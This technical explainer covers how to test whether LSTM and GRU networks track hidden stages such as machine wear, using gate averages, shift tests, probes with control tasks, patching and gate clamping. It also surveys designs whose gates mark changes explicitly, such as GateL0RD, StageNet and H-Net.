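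A GRU can even keep changing state with constant gates and no input. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, constructed a two-unit example in continuous time, again with zero gate weights. Its recurrent weights rotate the state by an angle $\alpha$ and enlarge it:

$$U_h = 3\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}$$

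The paper prints 3/2 instead of 3, but only 3 fits the reported behaviour, because the reset gate of 0.5 halves the recurrent signal. At an angle of 60 degrees, the network comes to rest. Below about 47 degrees, it circles indefinitely, and each circuit takes longer as the angle decreases.

Jordan and colleagues argue that the update gate changes only the speed of a GRU, not the layout of its dynamics. But the network follows the same path only if all units have the same update gate value at each moment. If one unit moves faster than another, its path can change, and the network may end up at a different attractor.

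These constructions do not show that training produces such networks. Jordan and colleagues also trained two-unit GRUs to predict a standard nonlinear oscillator, and the networks learned to cycle. But the gates may still vary in a network that has learned a cycle, or in one that has the same fixed-point map as an ungated network.

The closest observed case of switching without gates is probably Siems and colleagues' DeltaNet, in which the crucial head's write strength stayed near 2 while the stored items changed places. But write strength is not strictly a gate, and the input included a command for each swap. The evidence from ordinary LSTMs points against switching without gates. The gates of Lakretz and colleagues' number units changed at the subject of the sentence, and individual gates varied considerably in Foo and Chang's networks on hidden Markov data.

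The idea that a trained LSTM or GRU can switch states while its gates stay nearly constant remains an inference from the equations and from ungated networks. One could test it by fixing every gate at its average value over time and checking whether the network still changes state at the same moments. If it did, those transitions would not require its gates to change.

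## How can one test whether a recurrent model tracks latent stages?

Fixing every gate at its average value is a drastic intervention, and its effect is hard to interpret without knowing how the network normally behaves. A researcher would usually start with easier tests that only record the network's activity. These can show whether the activity changes when the stage does and whether the stage can be decoded from it. Interventions come last, and only they can show whether the network uses that information.

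### Data with known change points

Simulated data are the best place to start because their change points are known. Real data are harder to score. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) had five people mark the abrupt changes in each of 37 real series, so they needed scores that allow for several sets of answers. They also warn that a simulation favours detection methods that share its assumptions, but this matters less when studying what one network does.

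Suppose that an engineer repairs the machine from the earlier example when it is worn, so that it switches between healthy and worn with a 2% chance per hour in either direction. A run of 1,000 hours then has about 20 changes. The readings still scatter around 1.0 or 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The researcher trains an LSTM to predict the next reading, without giving it the stages, and tests it on new runs.

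The simulation should also break any link between the stage and something easier to track. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read a sequence of symbols and, after a trigger symbol, produce the same number of symbols. In one version, the same symbol appears before and after the trigger, so the current symbol does not indicate the phase. In another, which they used for transformers, meaningless symbols appear at random, so the count no longer matches the position in the sequence.

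### Averages around the changes

The first test is to take a window around each change, say from 20 steps before to 30 steps after, align the windows and average them. It is best to do this for every gate, the distance the cell and hidden states move, the prediction error and the raw readings. Breakdowns and repairs need separate averages, because a gate that rises at one and falls at the other would otherwise look flat.

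The one-cell LSTM with fixed gates shows why the plot should include displacement. Its gates stay constant, but if we ignore noise, its cell state doesn't move until the machine wears out. It then moves by 0.05 at the first worn reading, and by the 14th it moves about half as far per reading.

A researcher could score such a pattern by marking sharp falls in a forget gate and counting a mark as correct if it lies within 5 steps of a change. Each of the 20 changes has a window of 11 steps, so the windows cover at most 220 of the 1,000 steps, or 22%. Random marks would therefore have up to 22% precision. Placing a mark every 11 steps, without looking at the data, would find every change and give an F1-score of 0.36.

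Only one mark should count for each change, as under the strict matching rule for speech boundaries. Van den Burg and Williams follow this rule, as does *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026).

The window also has to allow for the time detection takes. With typical readings, an ideal observer of this machine judges the new stage more likely than not only at the sixth reading from that stage, five steps after the first and at the edge of the window. Real readings are noisy, so many correct detections would come later and count as false alarms. For a left-to-right network, a window from 0 to 10 steps after the change is better, and it covers the same share of the series.

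The threshold for a "sharp" fall has to be set on runs not used for the test. In van den Burg and Williams's comparison, Adams and MacKay's method had an average F1-score of 0.66 on single-variable series with its default settings, and 0.89 when they used the answers to choose the best settings for each series. With default settings, none of the 13 methods did significantly better than a baseline that never reports a change.

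### Shifting the change times

Gate values and stages both tend to stay similar from one step to the next, and two such series often look related by chance. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated two-state series, 300 steps long, each with a 10% chance of jumping to a random state at every step. Fisher's exact test, which assumes that the steps are independent, usually found a false relation between the two series.

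Harris's remedy is to shift one series relative to the other, from $N$ steps earlier to $N$ steps later, and recompute the strength of the relation at each shift. If the series are unrelated and one of them is stationary (its statistics don't change over time), the relation is not expected to be stronger at any one shift than at another. A real relation should be unusually strong at shift zero.

With $N = 19$, the test compares 39 shifts, and the probability that shift zero comes out highest by chance is at most 1 in 20. Two shifts no more than 19 steps apart cannot both have the highest result within 19 steps on either side, so any 20 consecutive shifts contain at most one such peak. The probability can be nearly twice 1 in 39 because neighbouring shifts give similar results. In Harris's simulations, the test wrongly reported a relation for 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of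 1,000 real relations.

To apply this to a network, one shifts the whole list of change times and recomputes the average around them. How far to shift is a matter of judgement. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a paper on brain responses, points out that a small shift leaves a slowly varying signal almost unchanged, and that a short recording allows too few larger shifts. The test in *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) keeps every shift at least 30 steps away from zero. Harris's test includes the small shifts and compensates with a stricter threshold.

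With simulated data, a simpler null is to pair the gates from one run with the change times from another. This also works for a machine that nobody repairs. Such a machine always starts healthy, so its stages are not stationary, and shifting them in time would make an unfair comparison.

A gate that passes either test still has to do better than the raw input and the gates of an untrained network. For this machine, a running average of the readings is a fair baseline for the input.

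### Decoding the stage

Averages can miss information that is spread over many units. To look for such information, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema specified what a network would have to store at each step if it followed a particular strategy, then trained a probe to read those values from its activity (*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*).

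Their network was a GRU with 15 units that read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and gave the answer. After reading the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), a network that solves the innermost bracket first should hold −1, together with the unfinished parts of the sum. A network that keeps a running total should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. It also needs a *mode*, which determines whether to add or subtract the next number. The mode is a good stand-in for a latent stage because the latest symbol doesn't always reveal it. In this example, a minus sign comes before the 3, but the mode is "add" because the whole bracket is subtracted.

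A linear probe identified the mode with an accuracy of at least 0.98 in expressions with up to five numbers, and 0.93 in those with nine, which were longer than any in training. In 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the decoded running total had a correlation of 0.95 with its target, compared with 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket strategy. Comparing two strategies is more informative than one high score because both sets of targets come from the same symbols.

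However, the decoded total changed at every step, whereas the strategy predicts a value that often stays constant and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that a more gradual version of the strategy would fit the network better. A high correlation can't distinguish gradual change from jumps, since even a straight line has a correlation of 0.94 with a staircase of three equal steps. Anyone looking for jumps has to examine the decoded values over time.

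The average also hid a systematic failure. The probes for the running-total strategy did badly on expressions such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). These should be easy for that strategy because all the brackets close at the end, so it never has to recover an earlier mode.

Hupkes and colleagues studied the hidden state. They left the role of the gates open and warned about probing them. The hidden state feeds directly into the output, so one can reasonably expect a linear probe to find useful information there. Gate values go through a multiplication and a nonlinear function before the network uses them, so a probe for gates might need to be more complex, and a complex probe may construct features that the network never uses.

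Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, probed the gates of an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. The probes predicted whether a sentence's main verb was singular or plural. In the upper layer, for sentences where the model chose the right verb, average accuracy was 0.91 from the cell state, 0.90 from the hidden state and 0.86 to 0.87 from each kind of gate. As in Foo and Chang's networks, the gates may only reflect what the previous hidden state contains.

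The same study trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly elsewhere, while those trained between the two worked at all the positions in between. The LSTM therefore seems to store the number in one form at the subject and in another afterwards. A probe trained only on the hours just after a breakdown might likewise fail later, even though the network still encodes the stage.

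### Baselines for probes

A powerful probe can learn a task even if the network has not learned it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk in ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the probe could learn only by memorizing it. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

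| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and lost most of its selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has used the property in question or something else. Low selectivity does not show that the property is missing. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

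Random labels must be assigned to something that recurs in both the training and test data. This would be words for text, and could be narrow bands of readings or the hour of the run for the machine.

An untrained network with the same design is a separate baseline. Even with random weights, its state carries traces of recent inputs, and for some tasks those traces are enough for a probe to succeed. Hewitt and Liang treat this baseline and control tasks as complementary, since the baseline measures what training added to the network and control tasks measure what the probe could learn by itself.

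### What else a probe may be reading

Even a simple probe can succeed when the network has inferred nothing, because the input may already reveal the stage. In the machine example, the stage can be identified 69% of the time from one reading and 94% of the time from the average of ten readings from the same stage. An untrained network that happens to average recent readings could come close to that, so 90% accuracy from a trained LSTM would be weak evidence that it had learned to track the stage. The fair baseline is a probe that receives the last ten or twenty readings directly.

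Elapsed time can also predict the stage. In the earlier example of a machine that nobody repairs, with a 1% hazard rate, the machine is more likely healthy than worn until about hour 69. Over 200 hours, a probe that read only the hour and guessed "healthy" before that point and "worn" afterwards would be right about 72% of the time. Many recurrent networks contain some trace of elapsed time, such as Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell.

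*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to check whether a probe is only recognizing position in a sequence. The study trained probes on language models to predict which internal states would succeed when patched into another run. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the machine example, the equivalent test is whether a probe can separate healthy from worn machines at the same hour.

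The third possibility is that the network represents only a coarser variable. Suppose a machine spends equal time in healthy, degrading and critical stages. If the network distinguishes only "healthy" from "not healthy", a probe could still identify the correct stage 67% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Nothing in the network would reflect a change from degrading to critical, even though the score could be mistaken for partial success at tracking all three stages.

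Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found recurrent networks that tracked only part of the state. Their LSTMs and GRUs read a sequence of 100 shuffles and had to report the arrangement of the objects after each one. One version had five objects and 60 possible arrangements (those reachable by an even number of swaps). For part of their training, all three LSTMs and all three GRUs tracked only the positions of two objects. Two objects can occupy 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of positions, and each pair leaves three possible arrangements, so the networks reported the right one about a third of the time. Each set of three arrangements is called a coset in group theory.

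During these phases of training, about 97% of the wrong answers put the two tracked objects in the right places and erred only on the others. In a version with all 120 arrangements, three GRUs first learned whether the number of swaps was even or odd, then also the place of one object, and then the place of a second. Two then learned to track the whole arrangement, while the third did not progress further. These sequences are not universal, since GRUs trained on the 60 arrangements with a higher learning rate never reached the phase with two objects.

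A probe for the position of a tracked object would have scored almost perfectly on these networks, even though they could not distinguish three arrangements from one another. It is therefore useful to check which stages a probe confuses as well as how often it is right.

### Fitting a discrete model to the activity

To use a probe, a researcher must decide in advance what to look for. An alternative is to fit a model with a small number of discrete states to the network's activity, and then compare when that model switches states with the true change points.

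One can fit a hidden Markov model to the vectors $h_t$, but it always returns the number of states one chose. The one-cell LSTM drifts smoothly from −0.5 to +0.5 when the machine wears out. A two-state model would split this path near zero, at about the 14th worn reading, and a three-state model might add an "in-between" stage that does not exist in the machine. The number of states should at least be chosen by how well the model predicts the network's activity in new runs.

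A switching linear system describes movement as well as position. In each state $k$, it assumes

$$h_t = A_k h_{t-1} + b_k$$

plus noise. With noise in the readings ignored, the one-cell LSTM follows $c_t = 0.95\,c_{t-1} - 0.025$ while the machine is healthy and $c_t = 0.95\,c_{t-1} + 0.025$ while it is worn. This model would date the switch to the *first* worn reading, because the direction of movement changes at once. The two fits disagree by 13 steps about when the same network changed state.

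For a single cell with steady gates in each stage, the fitted $A_k$ is the forget gate and the fitted $b_k$ is the input gate times the candidate. Here only $b_k$ differs between the stages. If the forget gate settled at a different level in each stage, $A_k$ would differ too.

Switching models can introduce state changes that are not in the data. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* that, on real data, these models often flip rapidly between states for no good reason, and that they handle gradual transitions badly because only one state can be active at a time. The researchers' alternative model lets states blend. They did not apply it to the activity of trained networks, but the decoded totals in the arithmetic GRU also changed gradually. They note that blended states can match human labels more easily because such states can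 take more values, so a better match is weak evidence of better states.

With a finite set of input symbols, one can try to extract an automaton, a table listing the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. The researcher groups similar hidden vectors into clusters and records which cluster follows each combination of cluster and symbol. If each combination nearly always leads to the same cluster, the table is a candidate description of the network. For a task in which the answer flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0, two clusters should be enough. The main test is whether the table, run alone on long new sequences, gives the same outputs as the network. Continuous inputs have to be sorted into bins first, and the result may depend on the choice of bins.

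Zhang and Li's networks come close to such a table. Zhang and Li averaged the hidden vectors for each of the 20 pairs of places. In four of the six networks, these averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 five-sided faces, and each shuffle corresponded to a rotation that moved every corner to the right successor.

Individual vectors scattered around the corners, but at each step their deviations shrank to between 36% and 60% of their previous size. This shrinkage is better evidence of discrete states than clusters alone, because clusters may come directly from the input. For example, a hidden Markov model fitted to the machine's raw readings would also find two stages, without a network. Zhang and Li used the true arrangements to group the vectors, so their result confirms a proposed table but does not show that an unsupervised fit would have found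 it.

### Patching in another stage

To test whether the network uses the stage, one can patch in a different stage by copying activity from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient). The recipient then continues with its own inputs.

In the machine example, a researcher could copy the network's state from a healthy run into a worn run at the same hour. If both stages are clear, the forecast should fall from about 1.49 to about 1.01. It should then climb back over several readings, as it does after a real breakdown, because the readings still come from a worn machine. Patching changes the stage inside the network without changing the readings. The gates will change immediately because they depend on the replaced hidden state. Any later changes, as the contrary evidence builds up, are worth comparing with those after a real change of stage. In an LSTM, the patch must include both the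 hidden state and the cell state, or the cell may retain the old stage.

Zhang and Li patched their networks halfway through the sequence and followed them for 50 more shuffles. The right answer was then the donor's pair of places, updated by the recipient's shuffles. Copying only the few directions that distinguished the 20 pairs produced this answer in 90.0–99.9% of predictions, almost as often as copying the whole layer. Copying everything except those directions preserved the recipient's own pair 89.1–99.9% of the time, which shows that the rest of the activity contributes little information about the pair.

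In two of the LSTMs, the important activity had seven dimensions, made up of a three-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part. Patching either part alone transferred the pair in only 16–21% of predictions, while patching both transferred it in more than 99%. Patching too little of the activity can therefore make a network appear not to use a variable that it depends on.

Zhang and Li also used these networks to show that an accurate probe can identify the wrong directions. They trained one linear probe on the raw activity and another after rescaling every unit to the same variability. Both decoded the pair accurately. Copying activity along the directions used by the first probe transferred the pair, but rescaling could make a probe pick out directions that barely vary in the network and have little effect on its output.

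Single units can be misleading in the same way. In a 20-unit LSTM trained by Grant and colleagues, two units closely followed the count. Copying both units' values from another run gave the behaviour expected from the new count only 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no clear pattern. Using a direction learned across all 20 units instead raised this to 82.6%. A similar direction for the phase (before or after the trigger) gave the expected behaviour 84.7% of the time.

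Such directions come from training on patches with known correct outcomes, so they bring back the problem of overly flexible probes. For GRUs that saw the same symbol before and after the trigger, Grant and colleagues' more flexible search succeeded more than 95% of the time with two different accounts of the solution, one with a single count that goes up and then down, and one with two counts that only go up. Steering the network successfully therefore did not show which account was right. The search did not work as well for every account, reaching only 89.4% for a third.

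A smaller intervention shifts the activity along a direction found by a probe. Giulianelli and colleagues did this at the subject of each sentence, changing the hidden and cell states slightly so that their probes' predictions came closer to the correct grammatical number. The model's accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, while its predictions for other words hardly changed. The gates also encoded number more clearly in the following steps, although the intervention had not changed them directly. Foucault and Meyniel's perturbation of precision follows the same logic.

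A patch can keep working after its effect has moved to other directions. In *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a patch along four directions changed the velocity of an object in a GRU that simulates moving objects. One step later, only 0.8–13.7% of the correction (measured by its squared size) was still in those four directions, but the correction continued to steer the simulation. Most of it lay in the directions to which the network's own dynamics would carry the original four. Re-reading the same direction after a few steps would wrongly suggest that the patch had disappeared, so it is safer to judge a patch by the network's output.

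### Holding the gates still

Clamping tests the *gates* more specifically than patching the whole state or ablating a whole unit, neither of which shows whether the gates matter. The researcher sets a gate to a chosen value and lets the network compute everything else as usual.

Suppose the one-cell LSTM normally has a forget gate of 0.95 and an input gate of 0.05, but both go to 0.5 for one step at the sixth worn reading. Ignoring noise, that step moves the cell from −0.27 to +0.11, so it gives the right stage from the sixth reading. With the gates clamped at their usual values, the cell does not change sign until the 14th reading. A researcher who checked the stage 30 steps after each change would wrongly conclude that the gate movement was useless. The test should instead measure the delay, because the gate movement lets the cell give the right stage eight hours earlier.

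Clamping a gate can also cause damage unrelated to timing. Wu and King, for example, fixed the forget gate at 1, which left their speech network unable to forget. Fixing gates at their average values is milder, but a network may never have had all its gates at their averages at once. Replaying gate values recorded during a stretch of another run without a change keeps them realistic, though they may not suit the new readings. If detection slows down under these replayed values, and replaying values from another change of the same kind restores its speed, the movement of the gates probably speeds up detection.

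Clamping one kind of gate or one unit at a time can narrow this down further. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) takes a related approach without clamping, tracing how a subject's number influences the verb along separate paths through an LSTM's gates and units. This can distinguish a gate that carries information about the stage from one that protects that information by letting it through.

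## Can a network be built whose gates mark changes explicitly?

Researchers can design a network whose memory stays exactly constant most of the time, so that each update is a distinct event. An LSTM's gates were not designed to mark changes, so researchers have to search for a signal and then test what it does.

A standard LSTM gate can't mark changes explicitly because it never closes completely, so strictly speaking every step is an update. One remedy is a gate that can output exactly zero, usually trained with a penalty on updates to encourage it to do so. Another is to represent the state with a separate variable that can take only a few values.

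### GateL0RD: a gate that can close completely

Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, start from the assumption that many hidden facts about the physical world stay constant for long periods and then change abruptly. A key stays in someone's pocket until they take it out. Their network, GateL0RD (for "Gated $L_0$ Regularized Dynamics"), has one update gate per component, like a GRU:

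$$
\begin{aligned}
s_t &= g(x_t, h_{t-1}) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.1)\\
\Lambda(s_t) &= \max(0, \tanh s_t)\\
h_t &= h_{t-1} + \Lambda(s_t) \odot \big(r(x_t, h_{t-1}) - h_{t-1}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $g$ computes the input to the gate, $\epsilon_t$ is random noise with a variance of 0.1, and $r$ computes the proposed new content, like the candidate in a GRU. The gate $\Lambda$ corresponds to $1-z$ in the GRU equations, so a value of 0 keeps the old content. Suppose a component is at 0.5 and the proposal is −0.5. If $s$ is −0.2, the gate is exactly 0 and the component stays at 0.5. If $s$ is 0.5, the gate is 0.46 and the component moves to 0.04.

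The training loss adds a price $\lambda$ for every open gate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j \Theta\big(\Lambda(s_t^j)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Theta$ is 1 for any positive number and 0 otherwise, so the inner sum counts the components that the network updates at step $t$. A gate value of 0.01 incurs the same penalty as a value of 1, so the penalty favours a few large updates over many small ones.

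A count is hard to minimize by gradient descent because $\Theta$ is flat on both sides of zero. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore use the *straight-through estimator*, which keeps the step function in the loss but treats its slope as 1 during backpropagation. For an open gate, the gradient of the penalty with respect to $s$ is then $\lambda(1-\tanh^2 s)$, which pushes the gate towards closing.

A closed gate receives no gradient from the penalty or the task, because $\Lambda$ is flat below zero. The noise probably helps. Its standard deviation is about 0.32, so a gate with $g = -0.3$ still opens in about 17% of training steps, and the gradient can then reflect whether the update was useful. Gumbsch and colleagues turn the noise off for testing. They found that more noise in training led to fewer openings without noticeably affecting accuracy.

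Putting this gate into a GRU would also keep the output constant whenever the state is constant, because a GRU's output is its state. In an LSTM, only the output gate could vary the output while the cell state stayed constant. GateL0RD instead computes its output from both the state and the current input, as the product of two small layers, so its predictions can change while its state stays constant.

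### Collisions on a billiard table

In one test, a simulated ball rolled across a table with little friction and bounced off the walls. The networks received only the ball's position, so they had to store its velocity, which changes little except at collisions. After receiving two true positions, they had to predict the ball's path over 50 steps.

With $\lambda = 0.01$, GateL0RD updated its state mostly around collisions, and on average about two of the state's eight components changed during a sequence. This suggests it stored horizontal and vertical velocity separately. The GRU and LSTM states in the same plots also changed more around collisions, but many of their components changed throughout the path, so they were harder to interpret.

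The comparison of states is based on example paths, and the number of components GateL0RD uses depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. In one example, it used two components at $\lambda = 0.01$, three at 0.001 and five with no penalty. Its predictions were most accurate at 0.001, about as accurate elsewhere between 0 and 0.01, and clearly worse at 0.1.

Gates also closed without any penalty ($\lambda = 0$), and by the end of training they were open less than half the time. Gumbsch and colleagues explain that a gate can close by chance during training and then stay shut if the task does not need it. A closed gate may therefore reflect the history of training as much as the stability of the ball's velocity.

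In a second task, the event times are known, so they can be compared with the gate openings. An agent walks around a room, and once it reaches a terminal, its movements also control a robot in another room. The network receives both positions but no signal indicating whether the agent controls the robot. At least one gate opened at 97.8% of the steps where control began and at 8.9% of all other steps.

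These rates look excellent, but the event is rare. Control begins in about half of the sequences, each 50 steps long. In 100 sequences there would be about 50 such steps and 4,950 others, so the rates imply 49 openings at the right step and about 440 elsewhere. Only about one opening in ten would mark the event. (This is a little harsh, since an opening one step late counts as a false alarm.)

The design did help in this task. In the training data, the agent's movements grew larger over time, a pattern unrelated to how the robot works. On test data without this pattern, GateL0RD's mean error was 0.0011, compared with 0.0118 for the GRU and 0.0173 for the LSTM. Versions of GateL0RD with sigmoid gates and a penalty on the size of the gate values did well on data with the pattern but badly on data without it, so it seems to matter that GateL0RD's gates can be exactly zero.

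The penalty is less suitable when the hidden quantity changes all the time. On varied movements of a simulated robot arm, whose velocity the network had to estimate continually, GateL0RD predicted slightly worse than the other networks when it used the penalty ($\lambda = 0.001$) and slightly better when it didn't.

### Copy, update and flush

Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, built boundaries into a stack of LSTM layers. Each layer except the top one has a boundary detector $z$, which is either 0 or 1. With $\ell$ for the layer, the cell state follows one of three rules:

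$$
c_t^\ell =
\begin{cases}
c_{t-1}^\ell & \text{if } z_{t-1}^\ell = 0,\ z_t^{\ell-1} = 0 \quad \text{(copy)}\\
f_t^\ell \odot c_{t-1}^\ell + i_t^\ell \odot \tilde c_t^\ell & \text{if } z_{t-1}^\ell = 0,\ z_t^{\ell-1} = 1 \quad \text{(update)}\\
i_t^\ell \odot \tilde c_t^\ell & \text{if } z_{t-1}^\ell = 1 \quad \text{(flush)}
\end{cases}
$$

A layer copies its state until the layer below detects the end of a segment, then performs an ordinary LSTM update. When it detects the end of its own segment, it passes its state to the layer above and flushes its cells at the next step. In LSTM terms, copying means a forget gate of exactly 1 and an input gate of exactly 0, while flushing means a forget gate of exactly 0. The network is therefore designed so that a closing forget gate marks a segment boundary.

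Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* that even the flush is not a complete reset, because the input gate and the candidate still depend on the previous hidden state.

Training does not impose a penalty for each boundary. Chung and colleagues suggest that the flush itself limits the number of boundaries, because it gives the upper layer fresh information but erases the lower layer's memory. On a passage of 270 characters, the three layers made 270, 56 and 9 updates, for a total of 335, compared with 810 for a standard three-layer network.

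The first layer's detector tended to fire at spaces or just after them, and also inside some words, for example between "tele" and "phone", where several continuations are possible. The second layer's boundaries were harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues judged this from example lines and did not score the boundaries. The input also shows the likely boundaries directly, as spaces in the text and pen lifts in the handwriting data.

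### A gate that decides when to look again

*Skip RNN* (Campos, Jou and colleagues, 2017) uses a binary gate to save computation. The network either updates its whole state or copies the previous one and ignores the current input. Training can include a small penalty for each update.

The gate can't react to what happens while it is closed. After an update, the network computes an increment from its state and adds it to a running total at each step until the total reaches 0.5. With an increment of 0.12, the total is 0.48 after four steps and 0.60 after five, so the network skips four inputs and reads the fifth. The network sets the length of this gap before any of those inputs arrive, so the gate would not open sooner if a machine wore out during the gap. An update therefore means that the scheduled gap has ended.

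In these experiments, the task closest to having known events was adding two marked numbers in a sequence of 50. When trained with a small penalty on updates, an LSTM with this gate solved the task while reading about 27 of the 50 steps (54%). Campos and colleagues report that the networks with fewer updates never missed a marker. An LSTM that skipped a random 20% of steps failed. The learned timing was clearly useful, but about 25 of the 27 updates fell on unmarked numbers.

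The timing of updates mattered less when the network labelled actions in video. A GRU that skipped 10% of frames at random scored 8.94%, the same as a version that learned when to update and had no penalty for updating. Learned timing clearly helped only when both networks read about a tenth of the frames (7.95% against 7.09%). Neighbouring frames are so similar that many different sets of updates work equally well.

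### Stages of an illness

Doctors want to know when a patient's condition enters a new stage. *StageNet* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) argues that an ordinary LSTM's gates do not show this clearly. It defines a stage as a period of consistent progression, such as deterioration or recovery.

StageNet adds a *master forget gate* to the LSTM. The network spreads a total weight of 1 over the $N$ components of the gate, and the gate's value at each component is the sum of the weights up to that point. The values therefore rise from near 0 to 1, so the later components keep more of the patient's history. The position where the values rise gives the stage variation:

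$$s_t = N\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde f_t(i)\right) + 1$$

If the gate is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), its average is 0.6 and $s_t = 5 \times 0.4 + 1 = 3$. If it is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), $s_t$ is 5, meaning the network has kept little of the history and the patient may have entered a new stage.

Apart from its scale, then, stage variation is one minus the average of a forget gate. It can also miss some forgetting. StageNet has a master input gate $\tilde i$ as well, and keeps the ordinary forget gate $f$. From the update equation, the share of an old cell value that survives is

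$$\tilde f\,\big[1 - \tilde i\,(1-f)\big]$$

If both master gates are near 1 and the ordinary forget gate is near 0, the network erases almost everything while $s_t$ stays at its minimum.

The patient records had no stage labels, so Gao and colleagues compared stage variation with cause of death, predicted risk and one patient's history. Among patients with end-stage kidney disease, stage variation was highest on average in those who died of peritonitis, heart disease or stroke, and lowest in those who died of cancer, which usually progresses more slowly. It also rose with predicted risk, from 0.354 at low risk to 0.437 at high risk, but this is weaker evidence because the same network predicts risk partly from $s_t$. In the one patient whose history they plot, stage variation peaked around 2012, at about the time of a heart attack.

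These comparisons suggest that the signal follows instability, but they don't show how often it rises at the start of a stage or at other times. A more informative test would compare the signal with the dates of heart attacks and infections across all the patients, and with a simple measure of how much their test results had changed since the last visit.

StageNet's better predictions don't show that its gates mark changes either. On intensive-care records, Gao and colleagues' full model scored 0.323 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.280 for a plain LSTM. A version with StageNet's other additions but an ordinary LSTM and no stage signal scored 0.313, so the stage-aware part accounts for only some of the improvement.

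### Learned chunks in a language model

Most language models read text in tokens that a separate program has cut up beforehand. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which reads raw bytes (for English text, roughly one per character) and learns where to cut. A small recurrent encoder turns each byte into a vector, and the network compares neighbouring vectors:

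$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t^\top k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned projections of the current and previous vectors, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. H-Net starts a new chunk when $p_t$ is at least 0.5, meaning the angle is 90 degrees or more. A much larger main network, usually a transformer, then processes only the vectors at the boundaries.

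The score $p_t$ also serves as a gate when H-Net expands the chunks back into bytes. H-Net mixes each chunk's vector with the previous result in the proportions $p_t$ and $1-p_t$. This smooths over uncertain boundaries and lets the training signal reach the boundary scores.

The number of boundaries is partly the designers' choice. Without further guidance, training might put a boundary at almost every byte or at almost none, so Hwang and colleagues add a *ratio loss*:

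$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big[(N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\big]$$

$F$ is the share of bytes that start a chunk, $G$ is the average of $p_t$, and $N$ is the target chunk length. With a target of six bytes, the loss is 1 when $F$ and $G$ are both 1/6, and 1.8 when they are both 1/2. The trained network produced chunks of about 4.8 bytes, so the target influenced chunk length but did not determine it exactly.

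Hwang and colleagues call the learned boundaries meaningful because of how they look in examples. They also trained a version of H-Net that always cuts at spaces and similar characters, and the version with learned boundaries predicted text better. This is good evidence that the learned boundaries are useful, but also suggests that the most useful places to cut are not just the boundaries between words.

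### Models with a variable for the state

The designs so far use a switch to control when memory changes. A switching dynamical system instead has a variable that represents the state itself, and each value of that variable has its own rule for how the system evolves. Researchers can fit such a system directly to the data or to a trained network's activity. A change point is then a step at which the variable's inferred value changes.

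The Gumbel Dynamical Model of 2025, in which states can blend, replaces the single value with a set of weights that add up to 1:

$$z_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\pi_t + \eta_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The vector $\pi_t$ contains a score for each state, $\eta_t$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and the softmax turns the noisy scores into weights. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the weights closer to a single choice. Without the noise, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. The model then predicts the next observation with the same weighted mixture of the states' rules.

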